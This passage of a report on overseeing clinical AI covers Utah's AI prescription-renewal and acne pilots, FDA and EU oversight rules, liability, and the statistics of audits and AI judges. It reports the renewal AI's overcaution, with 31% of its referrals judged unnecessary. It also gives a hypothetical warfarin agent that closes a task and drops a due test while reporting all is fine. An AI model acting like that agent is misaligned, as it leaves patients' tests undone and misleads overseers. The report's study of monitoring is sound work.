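The board's argument is weaker as a description of ordinary care. Doctors may be supposed to reassess the patient at each refill, but covering clinicians approve many renewals from a queue with little individual review. The fair comparison is between Doctronic and that queue, but neither side gave figures on how often ordinary renewals go wrong.

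The two sides have since moved closer. The board now has an AI working group that meets with the state's AI office and comments on proposals before approval.

### Whether the AI needs the patient's health record

Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient collected, but it does not reliably show test results indicating declining kidney function, a new diagnosis, or a hospital doctor's note telling the patient to stop the drug.

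The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) sets out three options. The state could require Doctronic to obtain the record or arrange a free video appointment, require it to recommend one of these and document why patients declined, or leave the rules unchanged. The office chose the second option.

Its main argument was that other prescribers, such as emergency departments and telehealth companies, also often work without the full record. Pharmacists in most states can give a short emergency refill from dispensing records alone. Utah limits these refills to 30 days or the amount last dispensed. A strict requirement could also exclude the people the pilot is most meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

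The office admitted that these comparisons have limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past test results also matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers the patient until they reach a doctor, whereas an AI renewal may replace that contact.

The memorandum is less convincing where it says the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Metformin was on the list, and the memorandum itself gives it as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. The list also included levothyroxine, which doctors dose using thyroid tests, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The office gave physician review in the first stage as another reason for leniency, but that review is due to end.

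For some drugs the office went further and proposed strict conditions:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart rhythm drugs | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding, stroke-like symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill; start with a 30-day supply; require current laboratory results and a physician visit at about day 90, then every six months |
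| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

This in effect makes access to records compulsory for blood thinners, which the office had refused to do for the whole list. Setting the requirement drug by drug makes more sense than a single rule for all 192, because a missing record matters much less for an antihistamine than for the blood thinner apixaban. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets.

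### What the first results show

After about three months, the state reported on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents, but that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. Physicians and the AI disagreed in some cases, which Doctronic's analysis rated from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, although the state judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The safety record at this stage reflects the AI and physicians working together, so it reveals little about the AI alone.

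Results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a renewal. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and the first physician would approve about 655 and query about 65. The second physician would share the concern in about 22 of the queried cases and dismiss it in the other 43. If the second physician were right, most of the queries would only have delayed a suitable renewal, but if the first were right, the AI acting alone would have sent out about 65 renewals too early.

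Second physicians did not reread the approved cases, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. If they had reread those cases and queried 9% of them too, about 59 more renewals would have come into doubt. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but the AI's mistakes could still be more dangerous than a doctor's.

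The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new drug or misunderstood an answer, the physician might have had no way to tell. They knew the AI's recommendation, which may have made them more likely to agree. A better test would let physicians read the patient's full record or talk to the patient themselves, and would hide the AI's recommendation until they had decided. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

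The AI's caution was easier to see. It sent 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals unnecessary. That is about 87 of the 1,000 patients in the example. In a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save some patients a delay, but it could also let through renewals that a physician would have stopped.

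In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the medical board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. It argued that agreement with physicians is not enough, because a system can match doctors in most cases and still miss serious problems or work badly for some groups of patients. This is a sound objection to relying on the 91% or 97% figure.

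The college also warned of automation bias, but this is at least as much a reason to doubt physician review, the safeguard it wants to keep. If reviewing physicians accept the AI's recommendations too easily, their approval protects patients less than the college assumes, and it also inflates the rate of agreement between physicians and the AI. Independent evidence on patient outcomes would address both problems.

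Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Utah's method "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He wants common standards for when an AI is ready to practise, similar to the licensing requirements for doctors. Company-by-company agreements make results hard to compare. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs under a similar agreement, needs more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Neither of Doctronic's figures, 91% and 97%, would meet that threshold.

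A pass mark of 98% may not be the safer standard, though. If physicians agree with each other on only about 90% of renewals, an AI could reach 98% because its cases are unusually simple or its reviewers rarely object.

### First prescriptions for acne

Utah went beyond renewals in October 2026, when Magic Health, which trades as Nolla Health, began a pilot in which an AI assesses acne and selects a first treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the pilot's launch.

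The AI has to diagnose the patient itself, without an earlier diagnosis from a doctor, so the state allows it far fewer drugs. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe drugs taken by mouth, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the treatment. Patients can ask for a free appointment with a physician at any hour.

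Here too, review becomes lighter in stages:

| Stage | What physicians check | What the AI must achieve to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusion across hundreds of cases |
| After-the-fact review | Physicians review decisions weekly, once patients have their prescriptions | Further state approval |
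| Sampling | At least 10% of cases each month, plus every adverse event or clinical disagreement | No further stage |

These are the state's general terms for pilots that diagnose and treat. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the specific terms for Nolla. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, prescriptions are reviewed after they are issued, and after that a weekly sample is reviewed. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to physician approval of every prescription.

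Nolla has published no results yet. Acne is a sensible place to begin because the most likely harms are irritated skin and a few weeks of using the wrong cream. But the exclusions protect patients only if the AI applies them correctly. It has to recognise when a rash is not acne, and it may have to rely on a patient's word that she isn't pregnant.

### A narrow task and a way out

Each of these systems has one narrow task, a short list of permitted actions, and a defined way to hand cases to a human. They differ a good deal in how many cases they hand over and in how soon someone notices a mistake.

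| System | Permitted actions | Cases for a human | When a mistake is likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Refer, rescreen in a year or reject the photographs | Suspected disease and unusable photographs | At the next examination |
| ChestLink | Report as normal or pass on | More than nine in ten X-rays in the Danish study | When symptoms worsen, or never |
| Automated insulin delivery | Raise, lower or stop insulin | Equipment faults and dangerous readings | Within hours |
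| Voice-based insulin AI | Change the dose within a clinician's plan | Problems outside that plan | Within days |
| Doctronic | Renew unchanged or refer | 28% of requests, plus approval of the rest in the first stage | Weeks or months later |
| Nolla | Prescribe a listed skin treatment, refuse or refer | Excluded patients, plus approval of every prescription in the first stage | Within days or weeks |

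The insulin systems have the most freedom to act, but the next glucose readings soon reveal a wrong dose. Slow kidney damage from a blood-pressure drug gives no such signal unless somebody orders a test. Doctronic needs good limits before it acts, because a bad decision may be discovered far too late to reverse.

How well referral to a human works also depends on the rule for choosing which patients to refer. Software that has checked patients' ages can easily refer everyone under 18, but unusual cases are harder to identify. Reviewing only the referred cases would never reveal the unusual ones that the software handled as routine.

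Limits can also loosen once a system is in use. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar and member of the state's advisory group on healthcare AI, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it received at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes, and Utah has about 40 new proposals to assess. Each extension may look small, but evidence that an AI can safely renew a statin is weak evidence that it can do the same for insulin.

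## What the law asks of the reviewing clinician, and who is liable

Most clinical AI still reaches patients through a clinician, whose review has two legal consequences. Before a hospital buys the software, a clinician's ability to review its advice can determine whether a regulator examines the product at all. If a patient is later harmed, having reviewed the advice makes the clinician the most obvious person to sue.

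### When American law exempts decision support

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside that definition does not need the FDA's authorisation before it goes on sale. The exemption, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers software whose intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

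- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
- it enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

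The limit on inputs excludes software that marks mammograms or reads electrocardiograms from the exemption from regulatory review, however carefully a doctor checks its output. But an LLM that suggests diagnoses from typed notes may qualify. If it does, the clinician's chance to check each recommendation replaces a regulator's check on the product.

The wording requires only that the software be intended to let clinicians check its advice, so a developer does not have to prove that they do. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. It adds that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice. But at a public briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials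 had no specific recommendations on what such tests should show. They also confirmed that an LLM can qualify if it lets the professional review the basis for its advice.

A clinician can have that basis on the screen and still not use it. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, for example, did not seem to check GPT-4's reasoning closely. Clinicians could be just as likely to skip close checks when using software that satisfies the FDA's recommendations.

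### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The four criteria stayed the same, and the guidance, which explains how the FDA interprets them, is not binding. The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA still takes "recommendations" to mean options for the professional to consider, so software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive falls outside the exemption. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

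For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would still regulate it as a device.

The developer will usually be the one to decide that only one antibiotic is appropriate. If the developer is wrong, the doctor sees no alternatives. Yet a list is not clearly safer, since Spitzer's radiologists accepted more wrong advice when they saw a list. Losing outside review of the product probably matters more. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses to reach clinics without the FDA vetting they would probably have needed before. They add that explainable output is not enough, because nobody has established how much information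 an AI should give a doctor, or in what form.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from the question of whether software is giving a recommendation at all to the question of whether a professional can independently review it. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* interprets the change as widening what software can do without counting as a device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's approach to urgent decisions has not changed overall.

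Covington's reading fits the FDA's examples better. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours is still a device, because the professional has too little time to review the basis for the warning. But the FDA has not defined which decisions are time-critical. At the March briefing, an official said that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not always fail the test.

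The guidance describes automation bias as including errors of both commission and omission, and says it increases in urgent situations that leave no time to consider other information. This is accurate, but time pressure explains only a small part of the over-reliance researchers have measured. In Rosbach's pathology experiment, a countdown raised reliance on the AI only slightly.

The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is, but not the clinician's workload. Renewing a blood-pressure drug is not urgent, so software that recommends renewals would not fail on urgency, even in a clinic that gives doctors fifteen seconds for each renewal. Utah's draft law does consider workload.

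The FDA does not extend the exemption to software that replaces a professional's judgement or advises patients directly. Federal law therefore gives developers a reason to keep a clinician in the process, whether or not the clinician catches many errors.

### What Article 14 requires in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a clinician's review does not exempt software from regulation. Instead, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system must make effective human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the provision, requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The company can build these measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

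- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The clause on automation bias applies particularly to AI that makes recommendations for people to decide on, which includes most clinical AI. But it only requires the supplier to help users stay aware of the problem. A supplier might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual and providing an hour of training, and the article sets no limit on how much wrong advice users may accept in practice. Awareness alone has often failed to prevent over-reliance. Choudhury's participants, for example, accepted recommendations they had doubts about.

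Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each decision. It requires at least two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, but has no equivalent rule for medicine. A hospital that lets an AI system act without approval of each decision might therefore comply by monitoring the system and keeping the power to stop it. This interpretation is untested because the article does not yet apply to medical devices.

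### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk because European device law already requires an outside body to assess them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Some lower-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside the category.

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, the rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

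Even after August 2028, hospitals will be able to buy some AI that does not meet Article 14. A company that sells the first unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a chest X-ray system in 2030 that a company launched in June 2028 and left unchanged. Companies that frequently update their software will lose this exemption sooner.

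How much of Article 14 will apply is also unsettled. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and in those areas it can limit several of the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight. Device manufacturers had lobbied for a single set of rules under device law, and the European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The final text kept them in that regime, but the Commission has separately proposed making device law the primary framework.

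The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level. This change may matter less than it seems, since training did not prevent over-reliance among the physicians in Qazi's study. However, a doctor who must answer for a decision now has a weaker claim to have been properly prepared for it.

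### The case that oversight rules shift responsibility to doctors

In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians to review AI output moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it. The text of Article 14 doesn't go that far, but hospitals generally use the software this way. In their view, the recommendation assumes that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably detect errors in systems they cannot inspect.

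Their main example is an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound. The doctor judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor can follow the AI or override it, and either choice may turn out badly.

| | The nodule is a benign cyst | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI | The patient has a needless biopsy and perhaps further treatment, which the doctor ordered | The doctor finds the cancer early |
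| Doctor overrides the AI | The patient avoids a biopsy, but the doctor has to justify and document the decision | The diagnosis comes late, and the record shows that the doctor dismissed a warning |

When the AI flags a nodule that the doctor thinks is benign, the doctor is more likely to be sued for overriding the AI than for following it. Suppose this happens with 100 patients, five of whom have cancer. If the doctor follows the AI every time, 95 patients have needless biopsies, but most will be relieved by the result and few will sue. Overriding the AI every time spares those patients but delays five cancer diagnoses, any of which could lead to a lawsuit. A doctor who mainly fears being sued will therefore order all 100 biopsies, though whether that is good medicine depends on how dangerous the five cancers are and how much harm the biopsies do.

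*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same risk more generally. When a partly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take most of the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong.

A clinician who sees one patient at a time cannot detect some failures. The legal scholar Nicholson Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, which summarises Price's argument, the algorithm had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A radiologist looking at a single X-ray cannot notice this, but the developer could have found it by testing the algorithm at other hospitals.

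The rules on independent review might strengthen a developer's defence. A company that wants the American exemption has to give doctors what they need to question its advice. If a patient is injured, the company's lawyers could argue that the doctor had what was needed to catch the mistake and should have done so. A warning about automation bias, supplied to comply with Article 14, could support the same argument.

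A reasonable reply to Toro-Tobon and colleagues is that doctors already answer for decisions based on laboratory tests and scanners they cannot inspect, and that a doctor with no responsibility for the outcome would have less reason to check the AI's advice. This supports holding doctors responsible for errors they could have found, but not for every error they approved. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility along these lines. Developers would answer for the product's stated use, limits and updates, and hospitals for choosing, testing and monitoring it. Clinicians would answer for interpreting the output in light of the patient's condition.

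### Whom jurors blame

Doctors' risk of being held liable depends partly on how jurors react. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. The participants judged whether the doctor was liable.

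When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less blame than doctors who rejected it. But when the AI recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar protection.

This pattern favours deferring to the AI. Suppose an AI recommends the standard dose of a drug for a patient whose failing kidneys make that dose dangerous. A doctor who notices has good reason to prescribe less. But if the patient does badly on the lower dose, jurors may judge the doctor harshly for departing from both standard care and the AI's advice. A doctor who follows the AI can cite both in defence, even though the standard dose put the patient at greater risk.

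But doctors act on what they expect jurors to do. Tobia and colleagues note that legal scholars had argued that following non-standard AI advice would increase a doctor's liability. A doctor who believes this may defensively override an unusual but correct recommendation. If the experiment reflects real juries, such an override deprives the patient of better treatment without giving the doctor much legal protection. The same fear of liability could also lead the doctor to accept wrong advice because it looks conventional.

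The experiment differed from a real trial, because each participant judged a short written story alone, while jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Every story ended in harm, so the results don't show how often patients sue. The experiment also took place before most people had used a chatbot, so jurors today might trust AI more or less than the participants did.

In many countries, juries do not decide these cases. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied the question in legal systems where court-appointed experts determine liability. Their title indicates that following the AI can still protect a doctor. Experts might care more than jurors about whether an override was medically sound, so it would matter if they too favoured doctors who followed the advice.

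Hindsight may add to the pressure to defer to AI. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer may be able to show jurors that the AI outlined a tumour and the radiologist dismissed the finding. The stored image would not show how often the AI had drawn similar outlines around healthy tissue.

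Some of the fear of liability may fade with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study in Britain's National Health Service, radiologists named liability as their main ethical and legal concern before the hospital introduced AI for chest X-rays. Some were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it, because they had the patient's history and earlier images and it did not. But these are feelings reported in interviews, and a single well-publicised lawsuit could change them.

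### Signing a decision and delegating it

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that traditional doctrine places liability on the clinician who makes the final decision. This basic position is fairly settled. A court will generally ask whether a competent colleague would have acted in the same way, and using AI does not remove the clinician's duty to meet that standard. The law has not settled how much of the blame others share.

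In principle, a developer can be liable for a flawed product. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* adds that a hospital may share liability if it deploys an unsafe tool, trains staff badly or fails to supervise the tool's use. In practice, the clinician is often easier to hold liable. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a discussion of the law in the UK and Ireland, found that courts seem reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI. Manufacturers often disclaim responsibility, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. If nobody can explain why an AI gave a particular answer, a patient may struggle to prove that a defect caused the injury.

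The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make some of these claims easier for European patients. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient can claim against the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence. The patient still has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, though legal presumptions can help.

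A drug renewal shows how delegating work to software changes who may be liable. Suppose the software overlooks an overdue kidney test, the patient gets another three months of tablets, and the drug damages the kidneys. If a doctor approved the renewal, the patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor did not notice the missing test. The doctor might answer that the clinic allowed only fifteen seconds for each renewal, which could support a claim against the clinic but would not necessarily excuse the doctor.

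If the software sent the renewal under delegated authority, no doctor made a decision about that patient. The patient's lawyer would have to show that the software was defective, that someone set its limits badly, or that the clinic failed to monitor it. A physician who reviewed a tenth of the renewals afterwards might never have seen this one. Responsibility would fall more on the people who could have prevented the error, but proving it might take company records and technical experts. The patient could therefore have a harder case than if a doctor had carelessly signed the renewal.

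| Party | When a clinician signs | When the AI acts within delegated limits | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Liable if a competent colleague would have caught the error | Probably not liable for a case they never saw, but perhaps for poor supervision or unsuitable limits | Largely settled for signed decisions, untested for delegated ones |
| Developer | Can be liable for a flawed product, but can point to the clinician's review | More exposed, because nobody checked the decision before it took effect | Unsettled, and varies between countries |
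| Hospital or clinic | Can share liability for poor selection, training or staffing | Also answers for monitoring, and for how the system refers cases to people | Settled in outline, with little guidance specific to AI |
| Insurer | Pays for a clinician's or hospital's negligence within the terms of the policy | May dispute whether the policy covers a decision no clinician made | Depends on the contract, and largely untested |

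Insurers could influence the choice between the two arrangements before courts do. If malpractice policies cover a signed renewal but not a delegated one, a clinic will want the signature even when the doctor adds nothing to the decision. An insurer with good data on both might charge less for whichever harmed fewer patients, but the results from Utah's pilots are still far too limited for insurers to set prices that way.

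## Overseeing a system instead of each decision

When clinicians approve every case, someone looks at each output, however briefly. An AI that acts alone needs other safeguards. Most proposals include a written scope of practice, staged release, sampled audits, monitoring of patients' outcomes, referral of some cases to people, and the power to narrow or suspend what the AI does.

Hospitals already supervise doctors similarly. They limit which procedures each doctor may perform, watch newly hired doctors closely and review everyone's work from time to time, but nobody countersigns every prescription a senior doctor writes. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes the same comparison.

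Suppose a group of clinics uses software to renew 1,000 blood-pressure prescriptions a week without a doctor approving each one.

### Writing down what the AI may do

Liu and Liu propose an "automation scope of practice", a record of what an AI may do and under what conditions. For the renewal software, it might list 12 drugs and require an adult patient, an unchanged dose and a kidney test within the past year. The record guards against scope creep, such as staff using the software for drugs or patients it hasn't been tested on.

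*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how a hospital could split its work into separate tasks and place each in one of four tiers, based on its risk, its urgency, how easy the output is to verify and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement. Tasks in the lowest tier, such as high-stakes treatment decisions that are hard to verify, stay with physicians. Drafting and summarising fall in the next tier, provided the output is low-risk and easy to check.

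The sorting is harder than it looks, even for a seemingly harmless summary. Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* that a single summary stored in the health record may influence later clinicians and other AI systems.

A scope of practice defines what the AI may do, and a safety case justifies allowing it. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 article on accountability and safety, describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a defined environment. For the renewal software, one claim might be that it never renews a drug when a kidney test is overdue. The evidence might be a trial on 2,000 old records, and the argument might depend on the assumption that laboratory results reach the record within a day.

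Writing down the assumption helps people notice when it stops being true. If the laboratory changes its computer system and results start arriving a week late, someone can see that the old evidence no longer supports the claim. But the developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to be persuasive, so a hospital needs someone independent to look for what the safety case leaves out.

### Releasing it in stages

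An AI that worked well in one hospital may fail in another. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that predicts sepsis, is the standard example. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, an independent evaluation found that it predicted sepsis poorly and could produce many alerts.

Staged release is meant to find such failures before they hurt many people. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to run an AI, each of which gives different information.

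In silent deployment, the AI processes live cases, but clinicians don't see its output. The hospital compares the output with what happened to the patients to check whether the software works there. This comparison can't establish whether the software improves care, because clinicians haven't used it yet.

Next, staff can review each output before using it. Their corrections show where the AI goes wrong, but a lack of corrections may mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking carefully. Some corrections are also mistaken. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of its disagreements with human reviewers were due to human error. Someone therefore has to determine who was right before counting a disagreement as an AI error.

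When the AI acts first and staff review its actions later, the hospital can check whether the staff find errors in time to correct them. A weekly review of prescription renewals would often happen after the patient had collected the tablets, though perhaps before the drug had done harm. In the fourth arrangement, the AI does routine work alone and people handle the cases it refers to them.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) would let an AI move to the next phase only if it met criteria fixed in advance, with named people responsible and a procedure for returning to an earlier phase. Fixing the criteria early matters because people who have spent a year on a pilot will be tempted to accept whatever it achieved as good enough. Poursoltan and colleagues stress that the arrangements need not follow one another, and that reviewing each output may remain the right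 arrangement for many uses.

### How much an audit can detect

After-the-fact review usually covers only a sample. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, warns that unsystematic checks by clinicians will probably miss important failures. It also warns that reviewing every message is impractical and tires reviewers until they make errors. A random sample avoids both problems, but a small one gives much less assurance than people tend to think.

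If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases reviewed, with no error found | Highest error rate compatible with the result | The same if reviewers notice only half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
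| 20 | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

So if reviewers find no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 30 wrong renewals a week in the example. To show with the same confidence that fatal mistakes happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 cases and find none.

The bound depends on how many cases reviewers check, and hardly on their share of the total. Checking 10% of 200 renewals means reading 20, while checking 1% of 50,000 means reading 500, which gives far more information. Rules that set the sample as a percentage, as Utah's do, therefore provide the least assurance when a service is small and new.

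The last column of the table is not especially pessimistic. Choudhury's participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw, and auditors may be just as likely to do so unless they decide before seeing the AI's answer.

Reviewers are also slow to detect problems from small weekly samples. If 2% of renewals are wrong, a sample of 20 has a one-in-three chance of containing any error, since 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> is 0.33. There is about a one-in-five chance that four weeks of samples would contain no errors, during which some 80 patients could receive a wrong renewal. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the chance that they find none in four weeks rises to nearly half.

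Detecting a change is harder still. Suppose a software update doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%. Over 13 weeks, reviewers who catch every error would expect to find about ten in 260 cases instead of five. If they investigate whenever they find ten or more, they have a 4% chance of a false alarm in any 13-week period, but only about a 60% chance of noticing the doubled rate.

### Using AI to choose the cases

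Hospitals can check more of an AI's work by having a second AI grade it. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) call such a grader an AI judge in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. They report that one company's system alone drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week, far more than clinicians could read.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 weekly renewals are wrong, and a judge flags 50, including ten of the wrong ones. Reviewing the flagged renewals would correct ten errors. The other ten are among the 950 the judge passed, and a weekly random sample of 50 of those would contain about one error every two weeks. Reviewing the sample would correct few errors, but without it nobody would learn that the judge misses half of the errors.

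AI judges can miss far more than that. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care in which AI judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In other research, judges detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at detecting that a fact was missing from a note. Such an omission could be fatal, for example if the note leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

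A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes all five and wrongly flags five safe ones still agrees with the clinicians on 90.

Auditors also need a rule for deciding what counts as an error. Three academic urologists reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations. They applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but their agreement on which warnings were meaningful was only slight to fair. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's opinion was used as the standard.

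### Harm that no single decision shows

An audit of individual decisions can miss harm that builds up across several of them. Liu and Liu give the example of a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, and is travelling when a test is due. An AI agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. An auditor who looked at any one of these steps might well approve it, but closing the task removes the only reminder and leaves nobody responsible for the test.

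Liu and Liu suggest a ledger of unfinished obligations, each with a deadline and a responsible person. The warfarin test would stay on the ledger until someone had reviewed a result that belonged to the right patient. Separate software that the agent could not alter would check for overdue items. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this works better than existing safeguards.

Monitoring patients' health can reveal harm that reviewers overlook because they share the AI's assumptions. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* says complaints and reports of serious incidents are not enough for this. Slow kidney damage prompts no complaint, so the clinics would have to look for it, for example by comparing their patients' kidney tests and hospital admissions with those of similar patients whose doctors still handle renewals.

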